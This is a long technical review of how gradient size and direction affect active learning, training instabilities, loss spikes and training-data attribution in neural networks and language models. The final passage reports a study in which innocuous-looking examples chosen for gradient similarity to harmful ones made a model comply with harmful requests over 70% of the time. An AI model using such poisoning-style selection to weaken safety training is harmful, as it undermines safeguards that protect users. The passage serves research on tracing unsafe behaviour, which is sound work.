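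In the map of VQA-2, by contrast, between 25% and 30% of the questions had low confidence and low variability, and label errors are too rare in VQA-2 to explain so many. Karamcheti and colleagues inspected 100 random hard-to-learn questions from VQA-2 and GQA, and all belonged to a few recognizable groups. In VQA-2, some required reading text in the image, such as "What is the first word on the black car?", and others needed outside knowledge, such as what a symbol on a car's hood stands for. In GQA, some had several valid answers, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds many things, and others required several steps of reasoning.

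Collective outliers are groups of examples that resemble each other but differ as a group from the rest of the dataset, so a single question about a word on a car may not look odd on its own.

Karamcheti and colleagues classed questions with a confidence below 0.25 as impossible. Active learning selected these disproportionately, picking many in the early rounds and moving on to easier questions only as the impossible ones ran out. The uncertainty methods picked them because the model remained uncertain about the answers. Core-Set picked them because they differed from the labelled questions, and kept doing so because the model didn't learn to represent them well. Random selection picked questions of each difficulty in proportion to their share of the pool.

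The maps came from models trained on the whole pool, but active learning trains on much less. In *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2023), which also found that active learning didn't consistently beat random choice, the map came from a model trained on 60,000 examples, while the active learner was trained on at most 4,000. As the paper points out, many examples that looked easy on the map were probably much harder for the learner.

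### Removing the unlearnable questions

Karamcheti and colleagues then tested whether the collective outliers were the cause. They multiplied each question's confidence by its variability, removed the questions with the lowest products from the pool, and ran active learning again. With half the pool removed, the active methods at best needed only a third to a half as many labels as random choice to reach the same accuracy. The advantage was smaller when they removed a quarter, and smaller still when they removed a tenth.

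Since at most 30% of the questions were hard to learn, removing half the pool also removed many others. Some of these were probably very easy, because low variability makes the product small even when confidence is high. But removing easy questions should mainly help random selection, which would otherwise waste labels on them, so their removal probably doesn't explain the result. The experiment helps diagnose the problem but isn't a practical remedy, because building the map required the answers to every question in the pool.

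One possible remedy is to map only the labelled examples and use that map to guide the next selection. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest training a classifier to separate learnable from unlearnable questions and updating the map every round. *Cartography Active Learning* (2021) uses maps to favour ambiguous examples and avoid easy and hard ones. It reports results comparable to or better than training on the full dataset.

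The study provides only indirect evidence about gradient norms, because its methods rank mainly by uncertainty or diversity and include neither EGL nor BADGE. A question whose correct answer stays at a probability of 0.07 has a large prediction error throughout training, so its gradient norm probably stays large, unlike that of a mislabelled photograph that the network eventually memorizes. But Ash and colleagues cite a finding from speech recognition that EGL and entropy select very different examples, so gradient-based selection might not fail in the same way.

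### Stronger models

Some questions are unlearnable only for particular models. The models of 2021 took their image features from networks trained to recognize objects, which prepared them poorly to read a word on a car. Current multimodal models can read text in images, so such questions may now be easy or informative. Questions with several valid answers should remain a problem, because no model can reliably guess which of ten objects on a shelf an annotator named. The recent studies below test the same idea in language models but don't repeat the visual question answering experiment.

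In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, labelled to show which answer people or another model preferred. They measured a pair's difficulty by its loss under models that hadn't trained on it. Training on the difficult pairs along with the rest lowered the fine-tuned model's win rate against a reference model's answers by 9.4% across four models.

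They then trained models of three sizes on pairs sorted from easy to hard, with ten runs per size, and estimated when performance peaked. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, did best after the easiest 64% of the data, and the largest, with 14 billion, after 81%. The larger model could therefore benefit from pairs that made the smaller one worse. They estimated the peaks by fitting a curve to results during training, which is less direct than training separate models with and without the harder pairs.

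Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of examples didn't prevent the decline, and Gao and colleagues conclude that label errors weren't the main cause. The result rules out that most of those labels were wrong, but not that a substantial minority were, because if 30% were wrong, flipping every label would leave 70% wrong.

Hard examples can also be the most useful ones to train on. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts each problem several times and learns from the differences between its attempts. Training on the 10% of problems that the original model failed most often improved performance by up to 47%, compared with 3% to 15% for easy problems. The model soon solved the easy problems every time, which left no differences to learn from, but it continued to have a mix of successes and failures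 on the hard ones.

If a model succeeds with probability p, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which is also the factor that measures uncertainty in two-class EGL. A problem that the model never solves has zero variance and provides no signal under GRPO, but it can become useful once a stronger model solves it occasionally. In ordinary training on labelled answers, however, an unlearnable question keeps producing a large gradient.

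Even with stronger models, uncertainty is not a reliable guide to which examples to label. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, four methods for choosing examples performed close to random choice, and the small differences had no consistent direction. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that selects prompts on which the model is uncertain, then pairs of answers that the model rates very differently. In DPO with four models of up to 7 billion parameters, the method brought little or no improvement over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

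Selecting the training pairs did help in one fragile case. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, some runs with random pairs badly damaged the model's general abilities, while the runs with selected pairs left them almost unchanged. The researchers tested only one selection method and no very large models.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that choosing the most uncertain pairs of answers can be worse than choosing pairs at random. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and averaged its scores on four tests. Random pairs raised the average by 0.046, while the pairs with the most uncertain preference raised it by only 0.016. Pairs in which one answer was probably much better than the other raised it by 0.120 or 0.127, depending on the method. When two answers are about equally good, the preference between them may be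 little more than noise. But when Melikidze and colleagues used the same data to train a separate model that scores answers, the most uncertain pairs did no worse than random ones.

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing gradient-based selection. Its method computes the gradient of the model's implicit score for each answer and selects pairs of answers whose gradients differ most, giving less weight to directions that earlier pairs already cover. It doesn't have to guess the label, because these gradients don't depend on which answer the annotator prefers. In tests with three language models and two datasets, it generally led to better answers than random selection, as rated by a reward model (a program that scores answers). The same type of program supplied the training labels, so the comparison doesn't show directly what people would prefer.

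Lin and colleagues also showed that the best data depends on the model. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two sets of examples, then trained both versions on each of three sets of preferences. One of the preference sets gave the best results for one version and the worst for the other.

The paper's method scales all gradients to the same norm before comparing them. This consistently improved the selection on a dataset of long answers to questions, but made little difference on summaries, which vary less in length. The paper attributes the improvement to removing a bias related to answer length, but gives conflicting accounts of whether longer answers have larger or smaller gradients. In either case, using the raw gradient norm made the selection worse.

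## What outliers do while a network trains

Nearly all the experiments so far compared finished models. Researchers can also record how each training step changes the loss on every example. An outlier can have a large effect on one step but little effect on the final model.

### Pairs of opposing groups

Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training image in each step. After a step, they picked out the images whose loss had risen most and those whose loss had fallen most. These were mostly the same images from one step to the next. They sorted the images by eye and found pairs of groups that shared a striking feature but had different labels.

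One pair of groups consisted of planes and other objects, both against a bright blue sky. Another consisted of cars and trucks, both with prominent wheels and headlights. When a training step lowered the loss on one group, it usually raised the loss on the other group in the pair.

Similar pairs appeared while the language model GPT-2 trained on web text. In one, a colon came before a new line in some passages and before the word "the" in others. In another, the full stop came before the closing quotation mark in some passages and after it in others. None of this text is wrong or even unusual to a human reader.

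Rosenfeld and Risteski also measured gradient norm and curvature for several pairs of image groups, and both were consistently much larger than for random training images. This is partly due to how they chose the images, since an example with a large gradient tends to have a large change in loss. But the selection method doesn't explain why the images came in matching pairs.

### How the losses start to swing

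A small calculation, based loosely on the model that Rosenfeld and Risteski analysed, shows what happens. Suppose that 2% of the photographs in a dataset have a blue sky, and half of those show planes. The network's output for these blue-sky photographs is 10 × c × w, where 10 is the strength of the sky feature, c is the factor by which the last layer amplifies everything, and w is how much the network uses the sky as a sign of a plane. The correct output is 1 for planes and −1 for other objects, and the loss is half the squared error.

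1. **The gradients cancel.** With c = 1 and w = 0, the gradient for w is −10 on each plane and +10 on each of the other objects. All of these gradients are long, but they add up to zero, so w stays where it is.
2. **The loss surface gets steeper.** The network also has to learn subtler features, such as those that separate planes from birds, and c grows as it amplifies them. This amplifies the sky too. The curvature of the average loss along w is 0.02 × (10c)², or 2c², so it doubles by the time c reaches 1.41.
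3. **The steps overshoot.** A step of size η multiplies w by 1 − η × curvature. If η × curvature exceeds 2, each step lands further from the minimum than it started, on the opposite side. With η = 0.5, this happens once c passes 1.41.

If c stays at 1.45 and w starts at 0.01, each step reverses the sign of w and increases its magnitude by 10%, as the table shows.

| Step | Output for sky photographs | Loss on planes | Loss on other objects | Contribution to the average loss |
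|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.010 |
| 1 | −0.16 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.010 |
| 24 | 1.51 | 0.13 | 3.15 | 0.033 |
| 25 | −1.66 | 3.55 | 0.22 | 0.038 |

By step 25, the loss on planes is jumping between about 0.1 and 3.5, yet the average loss over the whole dataset has risen by less than 0.03. Someone watching only the average wouldn't notice the swings until they got much larger and the loss spiked.

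The swings can also end by themselves. As w grows, the gradient that pushes c down also grows, and a smaller c makes the surface less steep. In a real network, the parameters may instead jump to a different region where the loss is low.

### Evidence and conjecture

Neural networks often train for long periods with the learning rate η times the curvature close to 2, a state called the edge of stability. Rosenfeld and Risteski conjecture that opposing groups are a direct cause of it.

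Their experiments support parts of this account. The pattern recurred in several types of network, although the groups and the order in which they appeared varied. When they fed a plain sky-coloured image to a network at different stages of training, its response first grew, then its predictions swung between classes, and then the response slowly weakened. The response kept growing in a network trained with steps so small that it never reached the edge of stability. They also proved that the loss surface of a simple two-layer network first flattens and then steepens in the direction of the opposing feature. They simulated the later swings but didn't prove that these occur.

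They also suggest that the swings help a network generalize, by weakening its reliance on easy clues such as the sky. This is more speculative, and they acknowledge that some methods improve generalization by reducing the swings.

These effects may not require unusual data. When a small network was trained to fit a smooth curve through evenly spaced points, two groups of neighbouring points showed the same alternating losses. Those points were outliers only in that some of the network's internal features mattered mainly for them.

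Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, tested the effect of the unstable state on different kinds of example. They trained a small network to tell cars from trucks until it reached the edge of stability. They then continued from that point in two ways, with the same step size or with half of it, which takes training out of the unstable state for a while. They tracked four groups of 50 images:

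- typical images
- images near the boundary between the classes
- typical images with flipped labels
- correctly labelled images that the researchers had altered to lie far from the rest of their class

At the edge of stability, the network learned both kinds of outlier faster and the other two groups more slowly. At least in this set-up, a larger step size therefore speeds up the learning of outliers and slows the learning of ordinary images. The effect weakened when there were more classes.

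The altered images within each class had all moved in the same direction. When Kwag and colleagues moved them just as far in random directions, the images' gradients no longer lined up with the steepest direction of the loss surface, and the advantage largely disappeared. This suggests that outliers affect training as groups with something in common, and that a single odd photograph may have little effect.

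The loss function mattered too. The main experiment used squared error. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the correctly labelled outliers' gradients shrank once the network had learned those images. Only the mislabelled images, whose gradients stayed large, kept the advantage.

### Effects that cancel by the end

Opposing groups can affect how a network trains without much effect on the final network. Suppose the sky photographs in the calculation are 20 planes and 20 other objects. The best output for a sky photograph is the average of the correct values, which is 0, so the sky has no effect on the prediction. Removing both groups would not change the best fit to the other photographs. Removing one plane would move the output for sky photographs only to −0.026. But removing all 20 of the other objects would move it to 1, and the network would classify anything in front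 of a blue sky as a plane.

Removing one of these photographs therefore has little effect, even though its gradient stays large throughout training. TracIn self-influence, which sums squared gradient norms, would rank all 40 near the top. That ranking correctly reflects the size of each photograph's gradient but doesn't account for the opposing gradient from another photograph.

The cancellation may be less complete in a real network, which has many solutions of similar quality. If the swings make a network rely less on the sky, as Rosenfeld and Risteski suggest, a network trained without either group might end up with different features. They didn't retrain without the groups, so their experiments don't settle this.

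### Loss spikes and the data in the batch

Outliers matter to developers of large language models because the training loss sometimes jumps suddenly, and a bad spike can ruin an expensive run. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, had roughly 20 spikes. Its developers treated the data as the cause, going back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipping the batch that had set it off.

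A loss spike can occur without unusual data. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives an example with two parameters and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2. Training starts where the surface is too steep for the step size. The loss rises tenfold within two steps, then training settles where the surface is flatter. There is only one example to fit, so it can't be an outlier. Whether spikes in large models arise this way is still unknown.

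*2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports evidence for both explanations. Long repeated strings in the training data often coincided with spikes in the gradient norm, and the larger spikes often came shortly before a spike in the loss. Masking the strings, so that they no longer counted towards the loss, removed many of the gradient spikes. Some remained, and the gradient norm still crept upwards over the run.

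The same strings also appeared in batches that caused no spike. This, together with the differences between models and data orders, means that a repeated string raises the risk of a spike but isn't enough to cause one.

Changing the parameters' random starting values also had a large effect. In a test designed to produce spikes quickly, the loss spikes disappeared after the change, and the share of steps on which the gradient norm was at least seven standard deviations from its recent average fell from 0.40% to 0.03%.

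*Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) finds that ordinary fluctuations in the loss stay much the same when the data comes in the same order, even if the model starts from different parameters, whereas spikes depend on both the order and the starting parameters. Removing outliers from the data only partly prevents spikes, and the validation loss often still surges at random. This suggests that a single example is usually not the cause.

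In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced spikes by training small language models with unusually large steps. Skipping the batch that set off a spike and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only postponed the next one. Masking high-loss tokens, as little as 0.2% of the total, removed the visible spikes, but the models then learned less well, so some of the text that destabilized training seems to have been useful. Adding adjustable scales to the models' normalization layers greatly reduced the spikes without changing the data.

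Another, slower kind of failure appeared only late in training. In the runs studied, using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer prevented it.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes one of the clearest cases of data interacting with the state of the model. While the team was training a model with 375 billion parameters, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The team resumed several times from a checkpoint at step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within a few steps of it. When they went back to step 196,000, the model passed the same point without a spike. If the replays used the same batches, as seems likely, the data near that step caused a spike only when the model was in a particular state.

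Many spikes leave no lasting damage. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes a pair of models for biological data, reports that validation loss was about the same in checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike. But *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an earlier model from the K2 team, reports that long spikes sometimes hurt performance on later tests, so the team rolled training back only after long spikes.

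*Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes how the developers of the Ling language models skip the update when a spike occurs and mix the same examples into later batches at random. This makes sense if the examples are harmful only at certain points in training.

### The gradient norm of a batch

The gradient norms in these runs are for whole batches, and a batch's norm is weak evidence about any single example. In the K2-Horizon run, a batch held 4,096 sequences of text. Suppose each sequence has a gradient of length 1, pointing in a random direction. The gradients mostly cancel, so their average has a length of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. A single sequence with a gradient 100 times as long would add 100/4,096, or 0.024, in its own direction and raise the batch's norm to about 0.029. But 100 ordinary sequences whose gradients happened to point the same way would have the same effect. Two enormous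 gradients in opposite directions, like those of the sky photographs, would cancel out.

A batch with a large gradient norm may therefore contain no outlier, and a batch with a small one may contain several.

The batch gradient norm is also a poor predictor of spikes. The K2 team estimated how the chance of a spike depended on the norm over the previous 100 steps, allowing for how recently the run had spiked or restarted. Only the norm over the last ten steps was clearly associated with a spike. When it was one standard deviation higher on a logarithmic scale, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in the first phase of training and 1.8 times as high in the second. *K2-Horizon* notes that such a late rise may already be part of the spike.

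Spikes are also rare. In the first phase, the part of the run that led to the final model had 83 spikes in 210,000 steps, or about one in every 2,500 steps. Multiplying the odds by 1.9 raises the rate to about one in 1,300, so almost every alarm at that level would be false.

### Gradient clipping

Developers usually limit the damage from a large gradient by clipping it. If the norm of the batch's gradient exceeds a threshold, they shrink the whole gradient until its norm equals the threshold:

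clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, threshold / norm).

OLMo 2 and K2-Horizon used a clipping threshold of 1. In K2-Horizon's largest model, clipping took effect on about 1.5% of steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second.

Suppose a batch has four examples, and the model has two parameters. Three ordinary examples have the gradient (0, 1), and an outlier has the gradient (40, 0). The average is (10, 0.75), with a norm of about 10.03. Clipping to a norm of 1 divides the average by 10.03, which gives (1.00, 0.07). This reduces the outlier's effect on the first parameter by nine tenths, but it also reduces the ordinary examples' effect on the second parameter by the same fraction. Without the outlier, the average gradient would be (0, 1), and clipping would not change it.

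The standard TracIn formula gives the outlier the wrong score because it assumes that the step follows the unclipped gradient. For a test example with gradient (1, 0), it overstates the outlier's direct effect about tenfold. It also misses the outlier's indirect effect on a test example with gradient (0, 1). The score there is zero because the two gradients are at right angles, but the outlier prevented more than 90% of the progress that the step would have made on that example.

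An outlier can also affect later steps. Most language models train with Adam or a close relative, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the parameter's step by the square root of the second average. With the settings in *K2-Horizon*, each new squared gradient gets a weight of 0.05. If a parameter's gradient usually has a size of 1 and a bad batch produces 10, the average of the squared gradient jumps from 1 to 0.95 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95. Its square root is 2.44, so the next ordinary gradients move that parameter less than half as far as usual.

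Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AdaGC* that spikes with different causes all spread through abnormal gradients that distort the running averages. In one of their tests, resuming a run with the same data and random seed avoided a spike, because tiny rounding differences changed the outcome. Clipping limits the distortion because it happens before the gradient enters the averages.

A single threshold for the whole model can still miss a sudden jump in one part of it. Wang and colleagues gave each block of parameters its own threshold, based on a running average of that block's past gradient norms. This eliminated spikes in the three main models they tested and improved their accuracy on later tests by 1.3% to 2.5% over ordinary clipping. In the settings they compared for one of these models, clipping began when a norm was 3% to 5% above its average, so the method evens out gradient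 sizes generally rather than acting only on extreme outliers.

Rosenfeld and Risteski also found that networks can train well without using the full size of large gradients. They wrote a version of gradient descent that moves a parameter by a fixed amount whenever its gradient is above a threshold. It matched Adam on image classifiers and in the early training of GPT-2.

Methods that work backwards through the actual training run, such as MAGIC in the Wikipedia study, can in principle account for clipping and the optimizer's running averages. Influence functions and the usual form of TracIn leave out both.

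## Attribution in language models

A language model predicts every token in a training passage, so the gradient of one passage combines hundreds or thousands of gradients, one for each token. Some attribution methods add these up, and others average them. Outliers appear either way, but adding tends to select long passages and averaging tends to select short ones.

### Length and extreme tokens

Token gradients partly cancel, as the gradients of the sequences in a batch do. If n token gradients each have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, their sum has length about √n and their average about 1/√n.

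| Passage | Norm if the method adds | Norm if the method averages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ordinary tokens | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 100 ordinary tokens | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 ordinary tokens | 31.6 | 0.03 |
| 99 ordinary tokens and one with a gradient of length 30 | 31.6 | 0.32 |

Summing the token gradients gives the 1,000-token passage a gradient norm ten times that of the 10-token passage, while averaging them gives it a norm one-tenth as large. A medium-length passage has the largest norm in the table under both methods because of a single extreme token.

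Token gradients in a real passage are related, because the tokens share a subject and a style. If a passage repeats one phrase so often that its token gradients all point the same way, they don't cancel when added. For 1,000 gradients of length 1, the sum would have a length of 1,000, compared with about 31.6 if they were unrelated, and the average would have a length of 1 instead of about 0.03. Repetition therefore raises the norm whether the gradients are summed or averaged, unless the model has learned to predict the repeats.

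Choe and colleagues add the token gradients in each passage, and their method, LoGra, compresses gradients enough to store one for every passage in a billion-token collection. They found that outliers are an especially severe problem in language models, because a few tokens with very large gradients can dominate a passage's total. They used normalization, which reduces the passage's score but doesn't change which token dominates it. In the last row of the table, the passage's gradient has a cosine of 0.95 with the gradient of its one extreme token, so even a normalized score reflects little more than that token.

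An extreme token in the model's output can also distort the ranking. When the small model Pythia-1.4B produced a random web address, the top-ranked training texts included long lists of image addresses. Choe and colleagues suspect that the address dominated the output's gradient. When the same model wrote about the pros and cons of home robots, the top-ranked text was a news report of a criminal sentencing. They suggest that the model's rambling answer may have had no meaningful gradient, that the collection of training texts may have held nothing relevant, or that the report may have helped in a way people can't easily see. They didn't retrain their large models to test these explanations.

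LESS selects instruction-tuning examples whose gradients resemble those of a few sample questions from the target task. It averages the gradients of an example's tokens, and Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that an example's gradient norm fell as its answer got longer. For each of three tests, they selected 5% of a pool of 270,000 examples, once by dot product and once by cosine similarity, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on each selection. The table gives the test scores, with the average length of the selected examples in brackets.

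| Test | Random selection | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions with lettered answers | 46.5 (105) | 47.3 (11) | 50.2 (15) |
| TyDi QA | 52.7 (105) | 52.3 (20) | 56.2 (44) |
| Reasoning problems | 38.9 (105) | 37.4 (19) | 41.5 (101) |

The dot product selected examples that were five to ten times shorter than average, and on two of the three tests they were no better for training than random ones. Cosine similarity did better on all three tests, but it still selected very short examples for the exam questions, perhaps because the sample answers were single letters.

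Xia and colleagues don't consider the preference for short examples a failure of the influence formula, because a short example can move the model further in a single step if training averages the loss over each answer. In a long answer, averaging combines tokens that help with the target task and tokens that don't. The researchers would prefer to select individual tokens, but this takes too much compute in a large language model.

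Influence estimates in large language models are also very concentrated. For the outputs researchers have examined, the top 1% of training sequences account for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence. Each output may depend on a small number of relevant texts, but long gradients alone could produce the same figure. If 1% of the sequences had gradients 30 times as long as the rest and were no more relevant, they would account for 30/(30 + 99), or 23%, of the influence. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to check whether the same sequences rank highly for unrelated outputs.

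### Ranking with and without normalization

Chang and colleagues made the largest comparison of this kind. Their method, TrackStar, adds the token gradients in each passage, corrects for curvature and scales the result to length 1. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million web passages, then applied TrackStar to it using 5,415 prompts about facts, such as which country a college is in.

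To judge each ranking, they checked whether any of the top ten passages stated the fact. They also measured how a single extra training step on one of those passages changed the probability of the correct answer, which a useful passage should increase. They ran both tests on the web passages and on a separate set of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences.

| Candidate texts | Ranking method | Facts stated in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
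|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | Dot product | 11.4% | +0.35% |
| Wikipedia sentences | Cosine | 35.8% | +0.65% |
| Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 49.6% | +0.90% |
| Wikipedia sentences | Word matching | 77.3% | +0.41% |
| Web passages | Dot product | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Web passages | Cosine | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| Web passages | TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |
| Web passages | Word matching | 84.5% | +0.83% |

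Normalization tripled the success rate for single sentences. Without it, the ranking was almost useless for web passages, which can be up to 2,048 tokens long, and often returned long, irrelevant texts.

In the last column, training on the passages that the dot product ranked highest barely changed the answers, while training on those chosen by cosine had almost fifty times the effect. This result is more surprising, because a passage with a longer gradient might be expected to change the model more. Chang and colleagues conclude that normalization removes noise. The optimizer may also contribute, since it limits how far a very long gradient can move the parameters.

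For these prompts, the high ranks of the long passages look like artifacts. But the test is limited because it trains a finished model on a passage instead of removing the passage from the training data. A passage that originally taught the model a fact may have little effect when the model trains on it again.

The table also shows that relevance to a human reader is a poor guide to influence. Word matching was best at finding passages that stated the fact, but training on the passages it found helped less than training on TrackStar's choices. Even training on Wikipedia sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52%. Some of TrackStar's choices supported a good guess rather than stating the fact. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor in California called Alemayehu Mariam. The shared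 first name probably helped the model guess an Ethiopian city, much as the "kov" endings helped with Russian surnames.

Some long or repetitive passages ranked highly even after normalization. For the model's incorrect answer that the word "Présent" is English, one top passage consisted of repeated notices that an entry was available only in English and various other languages. Chang and colleagues suspect that many weakly relevant statements can add up to a high score.

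A long, barely relevant passage can have a larger dot product with the test gradient than a short, highly relevant sentence. Suppose the test gradient and each token's gradient have length 1, and the part of each token's gradient that doesn't match the test gradient points in a random direction. If each token in a highly relevant 10-token sentence contributes 0.5 in the direction of the test gradient, and each token in a barely relevant 1,000-token passage contributes 0.05, the dot products are 5 and 50. Cosine similarity ranks the sentence higher, but only narrowly, at 0.88 to 0.85, because the random parts of the long passage's gradient largely cancel out while the small relevant parts add up.

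In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text for three epochs and tested it on an exact copy of a training passage about a military video game. An influence function ranked an unrelated passage about popular music as the second most influential. They say this is possibly because the method is biased towards examples with large gradients. A single case can illustrate the problem but can't establish its cause, and they didn't retrain GPT-2 without the music passage.

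### When the model read the text

Pretraining often uses each passage only once, so a passage's influence can depend on when it appears. An influence function uses only the finished model, so it gives two identical passages the same score regardless of when they appeared in training.

Wang and colleagues instead estimate the effect of skipping a passage at the particular step that used it. Their approximation, for plain gradient descent, is

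effect on the final test loss = η × t · (effect of later steps) × g.

Here g is the passage's gradient at the time of the step, and t is the test example's gradient at the end of training. In each direction, every later step multiplies the original change by 1 − η × curvature. If that factor is 0.999, about 37% of the change remains after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000. In a direction with no curvature, all of it remains. A passage with a very large gradient can therefore have almost no effect on the final model, particularly if the model later trained on many similar passages.

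In a small image classifier, these estimates matched the measured effects of removing single examples much better than influence functions did. Wang and colleagues then applied the method to a language model with 410 million parameters. Estimated influence was high briefly at the start of training, when gradient norms were large, then fell to a low level and rose gradually towards the end.

In a test of this pattern, selecting training data by gradient similarity only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as selecting it throughout training. This supports the account of which periods matter, but not the estimates for individual passages.

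### Shifting credit between books

In the twenty-book experiment, Keating and colleagues changed the scores without altering the text. Their model has 11 million parameters and predicts one character at a time. They had it continue 200 excerpts, ten from each book, and scored five characters in each continuation. For each of these characters, the 1,000 highest-scoring training examples shared the payment equally.

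The researchers used both TRAK and LoGra to compare the original model with three altered versions. They trained all three further on the 15 authors' books and had two of them also unlearn the five free books. The stronger unlearning used a higher clipping threshold for the gradients that pushed the model away from the free text. The table gives averages over five ways of dividing the books.

| Model | Accuracy on unseen text by the authors | Continuations matched to the right book | Authors' share under TRAK | Authors' share under LoGra |
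|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.681 | 0.674 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Further training only | 0.605 | 0.824 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Further training, mild unlearning | 0.580 | 0.792 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Further training, stronger unlearning | 0.484 | 0.821 | 0.26 | 0.60 |

Every alteration reduced the authors' share under both methods, even though the judge recognized the books more often than before. Under TRAK, the worst-hit author's share fell from 13 cents to 1 cent per dollar. In a separate run, Keating and colleagues trained a model on only *Romeo and Juliet* and the script of *Star Wars*. After similar treatment, the model still wrote about Luke and the Death Star, but George Lucas's share fell from 45 cents to 10.

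The suggestion that credit shifts to text the model has learned less well is plausible given TRAK's scoring formula. Chang and colleagues note that TRAK multiplies each training example's score by one minus the probability the model gives that example. Suppose the model first gives a probability of 0.5 to a text character in an author's book and 0.5 to one in a free book. If the first probability rises to 0.9 and the second falls to 0.1, the multipliers become 0.1 and 0.9. All else being equal, the free book's example then scores nine times as high as the author's.

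The results fit this explanation, but they are payments, not measurements of gradient norms. Most of the effect under TRAK came from unlearning, since further training alone cut the authors' share by only 9%. The free books' share rose from 28 to 74 cents while the model was being trained to predict them badly.

The free books arguably did influence the final model, because the unlearning steps used them, and retraining without them would presumably produce a different model. Their high scores may therefore reflect a real effect, though not one anybody would want to pay for. The original share of 0.72 isn't strong evidence that the scores were right to begin with, because paying training examples at random would give the authors about 0.75 if the books were equally long.

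The main limitation remains the fall in accuracy on the authors' unseen text. Keating and colleagues suspect that the extra training made the model overfit, which would also reduce the gradient norms of the training text. They plan to repeat the experiment on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters.

People who supply data could also increase their payments by making their examples harder for the model to predict, an attack that Keating and colleagues cite.

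### Answer format and content

Once a method removes gradient size, the ranking depends on gradient direction. Xia and colleagues argue that LESS uses direction to find examples that require similar reasoning. For a sample question in Bengali, it chose a question-answering example in English, while word matching chose a Bengali example of a different task. But examples of the same task usually also share a format, so the shared format could explain the choice instead.

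*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* separates the content of a question from the format of its answer. The researchers took questions from five tests, covering trivia, reading, mathematics, science and computer code, and rewrote them in seven answer formats. Two formats required a true/false or yes/no answer, four required choosing an option, and one required structured data. This gave 35 datasets, and the researchers used 64 examples from each.

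They calculated the average cosine between the gradients of each pair of datasets. Gradients within a dataset also vary, which lowers the average, so they corrected for this:

corrected cosine = average cosine between A and B / √(average cosine within A × average cosine within B).

If the average cosine is 0.08 between two datasets and 0.2 within each of them, for example, the corrected cosine is 0.4.

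The corrected cosine was about 0.4 between different tests with the same type of answer, but about 0 between sets of the same questions with different types of answer. The second figure was no higher than for datasets that shared neither task nor answer type. This pattern held in eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from the earliest stages of pretraining. The researchers excluded the layers that convert tokens to and from internal signals, so shared words in the answers can't fully explain the pattern.

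True/false questions about chemistry and history may both mainly train a model to answer "True" or "False". None of the seven formats requires a long answer, in which the content would affect many more tokens, so the result may be weaker for essays or worked solutions.

The paper also examines the examples that Xia and colleagues selected with LESS. For the exam questions, single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool. Written-out reasoning was 2.4 times as common for the reasoning problems, and short answers were 1.9 times as common for TyDi QA. These ratios can exaggerate the effect, since single-letter answers rose only from 0.9% of the pool to about 3% of the selection. For TyDi QA, however, the share of short answers rose from about a quarter to almost half.

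A preference for the right format isn't necessarily an artifact. The researchers acknowledge that training on examples in the same format often raises test scores, and LESS beat random selection. But a high LESS score doesn't show that an example teaches the skill in question. LESS might choose badly on data where format and skill don't go together.

### Tracing unsafe behaviour to training data

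Developers want to know which training examples make a model unsafe, especially when none of them looks harmful. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that selected 100 harmless examples whose gradients were similar to those of harmful ones. After a model was trained on them, attempts to make it comply with harmful requests succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics questions, so format may have contributed here too.

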